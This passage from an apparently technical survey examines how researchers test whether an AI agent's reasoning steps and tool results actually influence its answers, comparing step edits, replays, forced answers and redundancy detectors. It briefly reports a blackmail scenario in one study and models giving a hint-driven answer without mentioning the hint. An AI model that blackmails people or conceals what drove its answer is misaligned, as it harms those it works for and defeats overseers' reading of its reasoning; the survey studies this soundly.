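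On school maths problems, the average loss was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles, Gemma's loss was −52.5, and it answered 99% correctly. The negative loss means that Gemma's confidence was higher without the complete, correct written reasoning, which it evidently did not need for those puzzles.

Ye and colleagues define the reasoning horizon as the step, excluding the first, where an error does the most damage on average. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm, although their results vary by task.

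| Task | Steps in chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The horizon ranges from 63% to 100% of the chain, and only three of the nine values fall between 70% and 85%. On the logic puzzles, two models had their horizon at the last step. The results support the idea that influence can fade before the end of a chain, but they don't give engineers a fixed point at which to cut it.

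The design also makes the decline hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an error at a late step may have little effect because the model doesn't rely on that step, or because the earlier correct steps already contain enough information to answer.

### When the answer stays the same

The main objection to all these tests is that an unchanged answer is ambiguous. The model may not have used the step, may have noticed the alteration and corrected it, or may have reached the answer by another route.

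*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates some of these cases by examining what the model writes next. In one example, a girl has five apples and buys three more, and the researchers change the three to a seven in the reasoning step. If the model continues with a total of 8 without mentioning the change, it has bypassed the step. If it writes that the number should be three, it has corrected the error. If it continues with 12, the error has spread. A bypass and a correction lead to the same final answer, but a model that comments on the error must have processed the step.

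Reading the continuation is a good reply to the objection when the model comments on the error. It can't help with forced answers, which have no continuation. Even with replay, a bypass is ambiguous, because the model may have recognised the error and returned to the correct number without saying so.

A step can also score low because the model could reach the answer without it, and the score does not distinguish this from a step that contains nothing useful. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted or altered one step at a time, and attributes their inconclusive results to redundancy, since a model can often recover the answer from the other steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise notes that a step may add no value because the outcome was already determined or because the step contains nothing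 useful.

The sufficiency term in the True-Thinking Score partly addresses this objection, because it makes the answer harder to reach from earlier steps. But the model can still start again from the question or correct an altered number. In an agent's trace, the model could also reach the answer from earlier tool results, unless the analyst altered those too.

Macar and colleagues instead replace a step only with text the model might have written at that point. Such text should look less like an error and so prompt fewer corrections. In the blackmail scenario, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines of reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had generated from the same context. The generated sentences also changed the final decision much more.

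That advantage did not carry over to MATH problems, where handwritten sentences had no visible effect in 9.2% of cases and generated ones in 32.3%. Artificial edits may therefore be less of a problem for the True-Thinking Score, which was tested mainly on maths, than for tests of an agent's decisions. The comparison is indirect, though, because inserting a doubtful remark differs from altering a number.

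The result also depends on what the analyst does with the later steps. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced steps with irrelevant facts and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. In one test they let the model rewrite the later steps, and in another they left those steps unchanged. In a third, they deleted the step and everything after it. The table shows the average drop for a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained only for accuracy.

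| Test | School maths | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the step, rewrite the rest | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Replace the step, keep the rest | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Delete the step and the rest | 3.47 | 0.15 |

On the maths problems, a drop of 0.58 makes the original answer about 1.8 times less likely, and a drop of 3.47 makes it about 32 times less likely. Truncation gives much larger values because it removes several steps at once, so a high value doesn't show that the first deleted step mattered. If the later steps stay in place, they still contain results the model derived from the original step, which can preserve the answer. If the model rewrites them, it may recover. Swaroop and colleagues observe that the model has typically either ignored the replacement or corrected itself when the drop is below 0.5.

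Some errors make steps look more influential than they are. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) found that editing a step's text changed the answer 11.4 percentage points more often than a test on the model's internal representation of the step did.

Influence can also be spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first part of the chain and let the model finish. The more of the original chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An analyst who tested the sentences individually might find every effect negligible, even though the sentences together changed the answer.

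*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also tested hints, but left them in the question. Models then agreed with the hinted answer 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the hint, and in most cases no reasoning step had a substantial effect. The two results are compatible if the hint and the reasoning it shaped could each lead to the same answer. Altering a step would then change little while the hint is present, even though the reasoning can carry the hint's influence once the hint is removed. Similarly, a tool result that remains in an agent's context could make the reasoning based on it appear to have no effect.

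## What happens to the answer when a tool result is removed or replaced?

A tool result comes from outside the model, so an analyst can remove or replace it without imitating the model's own writing. Deciding what to do with the later steps is harder. In a replay, the agent runs again from the altered result and can make different calls, so the replay measures the result's total effect. The analyst can instead keep the recorded steps and force an answer, which measures only the immediate effect.

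Suppose an analyst changes the delivery date in the refund trace from 12 days ago to 45.

| Design | What the model has when it answers | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | the new date and a new calculation, 120 × ½ × 0.90 | 54 |
| Forced answer straight after call 4 | the price, the policy and the new date, but no exchange rate | a guess of about half the price |
| Forced answer at the end, later calls unchanged | the new date, but also the old calculation and its result, 108 | probably 108 |

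The design in the last row measures what *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* calls the direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the part that passed through later steps. Guo and colleagues used this kind of design when they replaced a result with an empty placeholder. Its weakness is that the altered trace may not make sense. For example, it may show a late return followed by the calculation of a full refund. In the paper's artificial four-step chain, changing the retrieved value left the old recorded copy in place, though the chain would have produced that copy from the new value only about one time in ten.

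### Deleting one document from a search

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) used replay to test the documents a search agent reads. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and answered 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and saw up to ten new paragraphs each time. For every paragraph the agent read, they deleted that paragraph from the search results and reran the agent from that point. This gave 23,322 deletions, not counting runs with only one turn.

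The experiment measured the effect on the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Answer quality is an F1 score from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. In the table, a positive number means the document helped.

| Effect of the document on | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | −0.02 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Quality of the next search | −0.05 | 0 | 0.44 |
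| Turns saved | 0.13 | 0 | 1.06 |

The zeros might suggest that most documents were inert. But a median of zero means only that no more than half of the documents helped and no more than half did harm. The standard deviation says more about how many answers changed. A change $\Delta$ in F1 lies between −1 and 1, so its square is at most 1, and is 0 if nothing changed. The average square therefore can't exceed the share of deletions that changed the score:

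$$P(\Delta \neq 0) \;\ge\; E[\Delta^2] = 0.412^2 + 0.0225^2 \approx 0.17.$$

At least 17% of the deletions changed the answer's F1 score. The mean change is close to zero because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The share of answers that changed may be higher than 17%, since replacing one completely wrong answer with another leaves F1 at zero.

Some documents in the experiment helped the agent search without containing the answer. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named her as Linda Lingle but did not mention her party. It then searched for her name and found the party. The agent needed the first passage to know whom to look up.

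To count such cases, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each document by itself to a model that had seen only the question, and checked whether the model's answer improved. By their measure, 35.7% of the documents were useful to the agent but not to this model. They call these documents bridge evidence.

The measure of usefulness to the agent combines the three effects. Each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the three are added, so a document with no effect scores

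$$\frac{0-(-1)}{2} + \frac{0-(-1)}{2} + \frac{0-(-2)}{5} = 1.4,$$

and a document counts as useful if it scores more than 1.4. A document that saved the agent one search but left its answer the same would therefore count as useful, although it was inert under the definition used here.

The 35.7% also depends heavily on how weak the reader was. Its average F1 was 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one, and only 3.3% of documents improved its answer. The agent found 36.9% of documents useful. If the two kinds of usefulness were unrelated, the expected share of bridge documents would be $0.967 \times 0.3685 = 35.6\%$, almost exactly the observed share. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make this point themselves and treat the lack of relation (a correlation of −0.026) as their main result. When they replaced the reader with the search engine's own relevance scores, the share of bridge documents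 was 27.2%, although they had to leave out the 59% of cases in which two such scores disagreed.

### Replays with nothing changed

An agent may give a different answer on a second run even if nobody alters anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each altered replay with the original run, but they report no replays of unaltered traces. To limit chance differences, they used the same hardware throughout and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token. They acknowledge that these steps do not make a model's output exactly reproducible.

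The remaining variation can be large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between evaluations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these runs began to diverge within the first few percent of the generated text, and that each difference affected what came next. Shah explains that rounding errors depend on how a server groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can replay a run exactly.

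*ReFold* (2026) reports results for seven agent configurations, each run twice at temperature 0 on the same 50 tasks. Six of the configurations solved 5 to 11 tasks (10% to 22%) in one run but not the other. The seventh did so on 18 tasks (36%). The 17% calculated above falls within the 10% to 22% range. The search agent's runs were probably much shorter, which gave them less opportunity to diverge, but chance could still explain a good part of the changed answers.

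Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect such noise to average out over so many deletions. That is reasonable for the mean effect, since chance should improve about as many answers as it spoils, but less so for the 36.9% of documents that counted as useful. A document with no effect would still count as useful if a chance change in the answer put it above the threshold. Noise also weakens correlations, so it could partly explain why usefulness to the agent seemed unrelated to everything else.

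Another finding, which doesn't rely on replay, supports their account. Names and topics that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. Some of them may have come from the question itself. In the full sample, such names carried over slightly less often from bridge documents (5.1%) than from documents useful to both the agent and the reader (6.2%). The team had expected the opposite and regards this test as inconclusive.

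Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the control that is missing here. They test whether one model can repair another's failed run by replacing a single action. Their agents work in a simulated online shop, handling refunds, cancellations and stock. The software restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The estimated effect is the difference between the two success rates:

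$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(\text{new action}) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(\text{original action}),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

As a placebo test before the main experiment, Canale and Soulis replayed 65 successful runs without changing anything, starting each from the first action that could not be undone, such as a refund or an email. In 24 of them, the agent failed at least two of its five new attempts. An analyst who had deleted a tool result from one of those runs and seen it fail might have blamed the deletion. The team kept only runs with stable outcomes. Among the failures they kept, the original action led to success in 3.5% of replays.

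The same subtraction would work for inert actions if $Y_j$ recorded whether the answer changed. Suppose an analyst deletes the loyalty tier from the refund trace and the answer changes in one of five replays. If it also changes in one of five unaltered replays, the deletion has no measured effect, but five replays are enough to detect only large effects. Unaltered replays also can't show whether an irrelevant edit would have changed the answer. Deleting even an irrelevant paragraph changes the model's input slightly, which could change a close decision. To measure that, the analyst would have to make an irrelevant edit of the same size.

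### Reversing the first reasoning step

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied replay to the reasoning of a GPT-4o agent instead of its tool results. For each question, the method reversed the logic of the first reasoning step and had the agent rewrite the remaining steps and the answer. A second model then judged how similar the two answers were. If the edit was substantial and the answers were nearly the same, the case counted as a violation, meaning the answer did not follow from the stated reasoning.

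The reported violation rate of 0.767 comes from 30 traces, which implies 23 violations, although the paper describes a set of 500 questions. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 59% to 88%. The paper also reports rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. Those three percentages would require at least 40 traces in total, so they can't all come from the same 30.

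In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning did not drive the answer, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to what it already believed. The result shows that GPT-4o could recover from one false statement about well-known facts, not that its reasoning had no influence. Because only first steps were edited, the agent had the rest of the trace in which to recover. The lower rate for mathematics fits this explanation, because an agent is less likely to know the result of a calculation in advance.

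### Forced answers before and after a call

Forced answers take much less computation than replays, so analysts can test every call in a large collection. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolGate* for an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about images. The agent used Qwen3-VL-30B and six tools for tasks such as reading text, finding objects and cropping pictures. Just before and just after each call, the team asked the model for its best answer so far and limited its reply to one letter. This gave results for 15,782 calls across five benchmarks.

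| Forced answer | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.3% |
| Wrong before, right after | 11.8% |
| Right before, wrong after | 9.9% |

The agent's calls corrected only slightly more answers than they spoiled. Both kinds of change count as influence when the goal is to find inert actions, so at least 21.7% of calls had an immediate effect.

Some of the other 78.3% of calls may still have influenced the answer. The test records only the model's first choice, so a call that raised the probability of the right answer from 55% to 95% would count as no change. The shares also add up to 100%, which leaves no separate category for calls that moved the model from one wrong option to another. The test also never replaces a result with a different one. It measures only whether the result changed the model's choice, so a result that confirms what the model expected will appear to have no effect.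 In the refund trace, the model would probably assume a full refund before call 4 and still expect one after learning that the parcel arrived 12 days ago, so the test would miss the date's influence.

The difference in a before-and-after comparison can also have several causes. *TACO* (2026) uses a similar comparison to reward useful tool calls during training, and points out that the difference includes the effect of any reasoning the model writes in response to the result. Making the call may also have an effect, whatever the tool returns.

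### The effect of merely making a call

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, separated the effect of a call from the effect of its result. They tested models that can zoom in on part of a picture. At each point, they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct option to the most likely wrong one:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option}).$$

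They measured this gap before the call, after the call with its real result, and after the same call with an irrelevant crop, which was the same shape but came from a random part of the same picture. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the difference between the two improvements:

$$\mathrm{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{irrelevant}} - g_{\text{before}}) = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{irrelevant}}.$$

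Suppose the gap is 0.30 before the call, 0.75 with the real crop and 0.50 with the irrelevant one. A before-and-after test would attribute the full 0.45 increase to the crop. The VEG is only 0.25, because the gap rises by 0.20 even with the irrelevant crop.

The table shows average results for three models on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. A VEG is "near zero" if it is between −0.01 and 0.01.

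| Model | Gain with real crop | Gain with irrelevant crop | VEG | Calls with VEG near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

For DeepEyes, 87% of the apparent benefit of a call remained when the crop was irrelevant, so that share did not come from what the crop showed. It may partly reflect how the benefit was measured, since forcing the model to answer just as it was about to zoom in may have made its pre-call answer unusually uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, an irrelevant crop had almost no effect on average, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have measured the benefit of the crop's content almost correctly.

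Replacing the crop with an irrelevant one is a better control than deleting it because the call, the format and the amount of input stay the same. But a random crop may include the relevant object, which would make the real crop seem less important than it was.

A VEG near zero can also mean that the model had already settled on its answer. Wang and colleagues label a call saturated if the gap was above 0.95 before the model made it, which left little room for improvement. Of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, 64% were saturated, compared with 37% of DeepEyes's and 21% of Mini-o3's. Qwen3-VL-8B's average VEG was about zero for saturated calls and 0.55 for the rest, so its crops did carry useful information when it hadn't yet settled on an answer.

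The team then classified whole runs, labeling a run "Calling Without Looking" if the model was saturated before its first call or if no call had a VEG of at least 0.01. These runs made up 34.6% of the total for Mini-o3, 58.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, 70.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 72.8% for DeepEyes. In about 58% of them, the model had already committed to its final answer in its reasoning before the call, compared with about 28% of the runs in which the team judged that the model used its tools well.

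The name "Calling Without Looking" is somewhat misleading. A saturated model may still look at the crop, and might have changed its answer if the crop had shown something unexpected. The rule also counts only calls that favour the correct answer. If every crop in a run pushed the model towards a wrong answer, its VEG values would all be negative and the run would fall into this category, even though the crops had influenced the answer. This seems to happen in the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, where even the best call had an average VEG of −0.43. But only about 9% of its runs were wrong, so such cases can't account for most of the 70.7%.

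A relevant result can also have no effect. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the crops showed the object the question asked about. Among correct answers on V*, 57% of DeepEyes's came from runs with at least one such crop, as did 43% of those from another model, Pixel-Reasoner. An analyst who treated relevance as a sign of influence would attribute more than half of DeepEyes's correct answers to its crops, although the content of most of its crops barely changed its preference.

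### When the whole run sees the wrong pictures

Wang and colleagues also replayed the whole run, replacing every crop with a random one and letting the models continue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on V*. In the last column, the models had to answer when they reached the limit of 12 calls.

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, answer forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
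| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 |

DeepEyes scored the same with real crops as without tools, and about the same with random crops. When the tool returned noise for a question about the material of a glove, DeepEyes wrote that the image showed a smooth, blue, flexible glove and answered "rubber". It didn't need the crop because the original picture was still in its input.

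When random crops replaced the correct ones, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell by 61 percentage points, even though the forced-answer test had placed 71% of its runs in "Calling Without Looking". The model often identified a crop as the wrong part of the picture and called the tool again, and 59% of its runs reached the limit on calls. Forcing an answer at that point recovered much of the loss, but accuracy stayed 11 points below the score without tools. Although the model often didn't need a correct crop, repeated wrong ones still led it to wrong answers.

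The choice of replacement also affects the score. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned a black image and 30.4% when it returned a random crop. In one run with the black image, the model treated it as a technical fault and went back to the original picture. An obviously empty placeholder may therefore reveal less influence than a plausible wrong result.

### Calls that only enable the next search

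An immediate probe can't detect the contribution of a call that only makes a later call possible. If the agent doesn't know Linda Lingle's party, a forced answer will be a guess both before and after it reads the passage about her. The probe would show no change, and the next search, which found the party, would get the credit. A replay without the passage could show its effect, because the agent would no longer know whom to search for.

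An agent working with an image might likewise locate a distant sign, crop the picture around it and then read the text. If the question is about the text, finding the sign does not answer it, so a probe after the first call would probably show no change. Liu and colleagues used their test to train a filter that skips calls. They acknowledge that the test may miss calls whose value comes later or is spread over several steps, and that a negative label doesn't prove a call was worthless.

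Bogdan and colleagues found that chain-of-thought tests have the same blind spot for plans. The problem may be more serious with tools, because a model can sometimes work out a missing idea but can't work out the contents of a private database. An agent that had only a customer's name might need one call to find order number 4471 and another to find the order's price. An immediate probe would show no effect from the first call, but the agent could not answer without it.

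### Corrupted results

Experiments show that replacing tool results with false ones often changes the answer, which is evidence against the view that most tool results have little influence. Liu and colleagues told a model that an object detector had not found an object that was plainly in the picture. The average probability that the model would say it could see the object was 0.993 when the detector's report was correct and 0.142 when it was false. Instructing the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the probability with a false report only to 0.461.

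In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three kinds of tool. They replaced the correct answer in web search results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They also inserted a false claim into document summaries written by another model, and changed the numbers returned by a tool that ran code. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the false content reached the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

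| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The override rate is the more useful figure here because it describes results that the agent didn't need, such as the calculator's result in call 7 of the refund trace. The GPT models in the experiment solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the false result on 49% to 60% of the problems they had solved. A removal test would tend to mark such calls as inert, while a substitution test would mark many of them as influential.

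This also helps reconcile these experiments with the finding that 78.3% of calls left the forced answer unchanged. Tools usually return correct results, which give no reason to change an answer that was already correct. Their influence becomes visible only when they conflict with the model's existing answer.

Agents sometimes adopt a result after questioning it. When two Qwen models adopted false output from code, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Yang and colleagues also found that agents often made more calls when results were corrupted. A corrupted result can therefore affect the trace even when it doesn't change the final answer.

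A result's influence can also depend on whether the model receives it from a tool. Six models adopted false numbers in 40.2% of cases when the numbers came from running code, but in only 1.8% when a user supplied the same output. The conditions differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to the tool, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole difference. Still, an analyst who tests a result by pasting it into an ordinary prompt may badly underestimate its influence in a real run.

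Some altered results have a weaker effect. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a test in which six models used a tool to read sections of a patient's chart. The experimenters altered the underlying records, so every call that read an altered section returned the new information. The best model scored only 0.273 for responding to the changes, and one scored 0.050, although all six looked up much the same information. Altering the source also avoids a problem with redundant calls. If an analyst changed the exchange rate in call 5 alone, call 6 would contradict it. Changing the rate at its source would alter both lookups and reveal their joint influence.

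### One result or all of them

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared removal with replacement directly in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the agent's instructions and tools the same and varied only what its searches returned. The table gives F1 scores on HotpotQA, multiplied by 100.

| Search results | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| None | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| From the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

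Removing the search results lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points, and replacing them lowered it by 63. The larger drop shows that the model relied heavily on its searches, even for questions it could often answer from memory. Removal alone would suggest that they had only a modest influence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 when given wrong pages on a related topic, nearly as low as with unrelated pages.

A single bad result did much less damage. When Qwen2.5-7B received misleading evidence early in the run but could find correct evidence later, it scored 39.1, 5.7 points below normal. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o also coped well with one corrupted result at the start, but not with corruption throughout the run.

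The same contrast appears between removing one document and removing all of them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, withholding every search result halved the score. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a model of the same size and family on the same collection of questions, and deleting one paragraph barely changed answer quality on average. The agents and search systems differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but overdetermination would produce this pattern, since several paragraphs may contain the same fact and the agent can often search for it again. An analyst who finds that removing one result has no effect should therefore remove it together with the other results that could have supplied the same information, as with the two exchange-rate lookups.

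## How often do detectors flag an action that mattered?

To count a detector's mistakes, an analyst has to know which actions influenced the answer, and logs do not record that. Most researchers have therefore compared detectors with labels from people or a judge model. The false-positive rate, the share of influential actions that the detector flags as inert, matters most here, but few studies of agent traces report it.

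### People's labels for redundant steps

In *Redundant or Necessary?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the most direct test, a set of labelled traces called RedundancyBench. They ran the model Qwen-3.6-Plus on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and kept the 200 of 278 runs that succeeded. They also inserted redundant steps to imitate unexpected events. The traces contain more than 8,000 steps, and the labels cover four kinds of redundancy.

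| Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Abnormal | the call fails by accident, for example because of a network error |
| Duplicated | the tool, arguments and result all match those of an earlier call |
| Incorrect | the tool is irrelevant to the task, or the call cannot run properly |
| Exploratory | the call is part of the search for a solution but does not directly contribute to it |

A program made the first set of labels by flagging calls that repeated earlier ones, calls missing from a reference list of correct actions, and messages with phrases such as "Network timeout". Six experts then corrected the labels using written guidelines and checked samples of one another's work. One trace took about an hour, and the team reports that the judgements were difficult even with the guidelines.

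Under the formal definition, a step is redundant if the task still succeeds when the analyst removes only that step. But the labels come from the program's rules, the guidelines and the inserted steps, not from removing steps. Two identical lookups are both redundant under this definition, while the rule for duplicates marks only the repeat. Taken literally, the definition would also make call 4 of the refund trace redundant. The agent has already acted on the delivery date, so deleting the date leaves the recorded calculation at 108.

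The exploratory category is also open to dispute. In the guidelines' example, a user wants to cancel flight FA-1003 and the agent also looks up FA-1002. That lookup was probably useless, but other explorations look useless only in hindsight. *LAMB* (2026) judges redundancy by what the agent knew before it acted, so exploring an unknown place is not redundant just because a shorter route existed. An unsuccessful search could therefore be redundant in one set of labels and necessary in another.

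Hu and colleagues tested three models on finding redundant steps. They gave the model one step alone, the step with the three before and after it, or the whole trace. When given the whole trace, the model labelled every step at once. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage, averaged over the three kinds of task. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of redundant steps that are flagged.

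| What the judge saw | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| The step and its neighbours | 20.5 | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| The whole trace | 13.4 | 22.9 | 28.8 |

The paper reports a best result of 24.88%, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with neighbouring steps. The paper's averages for GPT-5.4 (4.25, 15.08 and 16.69) are lower than those in the table. They match the result of counting the airline score twice and leaving out the phone company score. With a plain average, as used for the other two models, GPT-5.4 did best when it read the whole trace. This weakens the paper's conclusion that too much context makes detection worse, although the other two models' results support it.

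All the scores are low, and they vary widely by task. When GPT-5.4 saw the whole trace, it scored 57.3 on the phone company's traces and 8.0 on the shop's. In a separate test on the airline traces, the team gave GPT-4o the reference list of correct actions. Its best score was only 24.4, even though the program that made the first labels had used the same kind of list.

### Why F1 is not a false-positive rate

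Let $TP$ be the number of redundant steps that the detector flags, $FN$ the number it misses, $FP$ the number of necessary steps it flags, and $TN$ the number of necessary steps it leaves alone. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}.$$

F1 does not include true negatives, so detectors with the same F1 can have very different false-positive rates. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, of which 10 are redundant. A detector that flags 5 of the redundant steps and nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one that flags all 10 redundant steps along with 10 that mattered. The false-positive rate is 0% for the first detector and 11% for the second.

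| Detector | Redundant steps flagged | Necessary steps flagged | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 25% | 4% |
| Eager | 8 of 10 | 46 of 90 | 25% | 51% |

F1 also depends on how common redundant steps are. If they made up 20% of a trace, a detector that flagged every step would score 33%, which is higher than any average in the RedundancyBench results. If they made up 5%, it would score 9.5%. The large gap between the phone company and the shop may therefore partly reflect different numbers of redundant steps. Recall is undefined for a trace with no redundant steps. If such traces count as zero, they lower the average even when the detector correctly flags nothing.

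The published scores don't include precision, recall or the number of redundant steps, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from them. But Hu and colleagues released their data and code and printed their prompts, so anyone can rerun the judges on the labelled traces and count how many necessary steps they flag. The result would measure disagreement with the annotators, not the effect of deleting the steps.

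The false positive rate would probably be high. The paper reports that models often mistook necessary steps for redundant ones, and suggests that they failed to see what later steps depended on. The prompts may have contributed, since they included the instruction "Mark the suspicious ones as redundant". If the models were told to leave doubtful steps alone, they would probably produce fewer false positives but miss more redundant steps.

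### Coding steps and ignored results

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of coding agents and, in successful runs, marked two kinds as not contributing to the solution. A redundant step repeats what an earlier one achieved, such as reading the same file again. A trial-and-error step makes a change that the agent later reverses or replaces. Treating trial-and-error steps as inert is risky, because the agent may have learned what was wrong from a failed repair. That could have changed the final program even though none of the failed code survives.

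To check the labels, two annotators independently annotated 15% of the traces. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure covers only the step that first made a failed run go wrong, so it doesn't show how well people agree on redundant or trial-and-error steps.

The team's detector looks for steps that contributed to a failure. Its highest precision was 45.0%, with GPT-5, compared with 16.7% when the same model read the raw log. So even with GPT-5, on average 55% of the steps the detector flagged in a run were not on the annotators' list. Finding the cause of a failure is a different task from finding inert steps, but this result shows that a detector can improve a lot and still be wrong about most of its flags.

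A narrower test checks whether an agent ignored a tool's result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, on subjects such as finance and medicine. Each tool returned a value that differed from what the model was likely to remember. A model whose answer contained the tool's value had almost certainly used the result, and a simple rule labelled the result ignored when the answer left that value out.

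The rule makes mistakes when a model rewords the value, so two judge models also labelled each run, and the final label was the majority vote of the three. Across all the benchmark's labels, including those for other failures, both judges overruled the rule in 8.4% of cases. For ignored results, raw agreement among the three was 86%, but kappa was only 0.53. Soni attributes the low kappa to the rarity of that label, since raters can often agree by chance when nearly every case belongs to another category. The judges may also make the same mistakes, so the rule's label could be correct even when both overrule it.

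By the majority labels, 17 of the 19 models ignored a result in only 0.7% to 5.5% of the questions. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, did so in 11% and 30%. These figures come from tasks with a single tool call and a value that belongs in the answer. In the refund trace, only the calculator call would pass the rule, because the answer contains 108 but not 120 or 0.90. The price and both exchange rates would be false positives. The rule also depends on the contradictory values. With an ordinary tool, the model may answer with the right number from memory, and the rule would then count the tool's result as used even though the model ignored it.

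One study, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), does report a false-positive rate. Its rules flag steps that repeat in a loop or have an invalid format, which are much more obvious faults. On steps sampled from 1,000 traces for each of four benchmarks, the false-positive rate was 0.61%, and the rules missed 6.34% of faulty steps. A language model supplied the reference labels, so these rates measure agreement with that model. Even so, it is plausible that such narrow rules seldom flag useful steps. They would also flag nothing in the refund trace, where no call is malformed or stuck in a loop.

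### Which mistakes each method makes

Detection methods fail on different calls, so an error rate measured on one method is a poor guide to another's. The table shows four of them applied to the refund trace. A call counts as influential if it passes at least one of the tests defined earlier (reference, removal, substitution and range), so only the loyalty lookup in call 2 and the email in call 8 are inert. Several entries in the table are guesses about how a model would behave.

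| Method | Influential calls it flags | How it could miss an inert call |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing by copied values | 3, 4 | call 2 happens to return the number 120 |
| Deleting one call at a time | 5, 6, probably 7, perhaps 3 and 4 | the answer changes by chance in a replay |
| Forced answer before and after each call | 4, 6, 7, perhaps 3 | making a call changes the answer, whatever it returns |
| Judge model reading the trace | 4, perhaps 6 | the call looks like a sensible thing to do |

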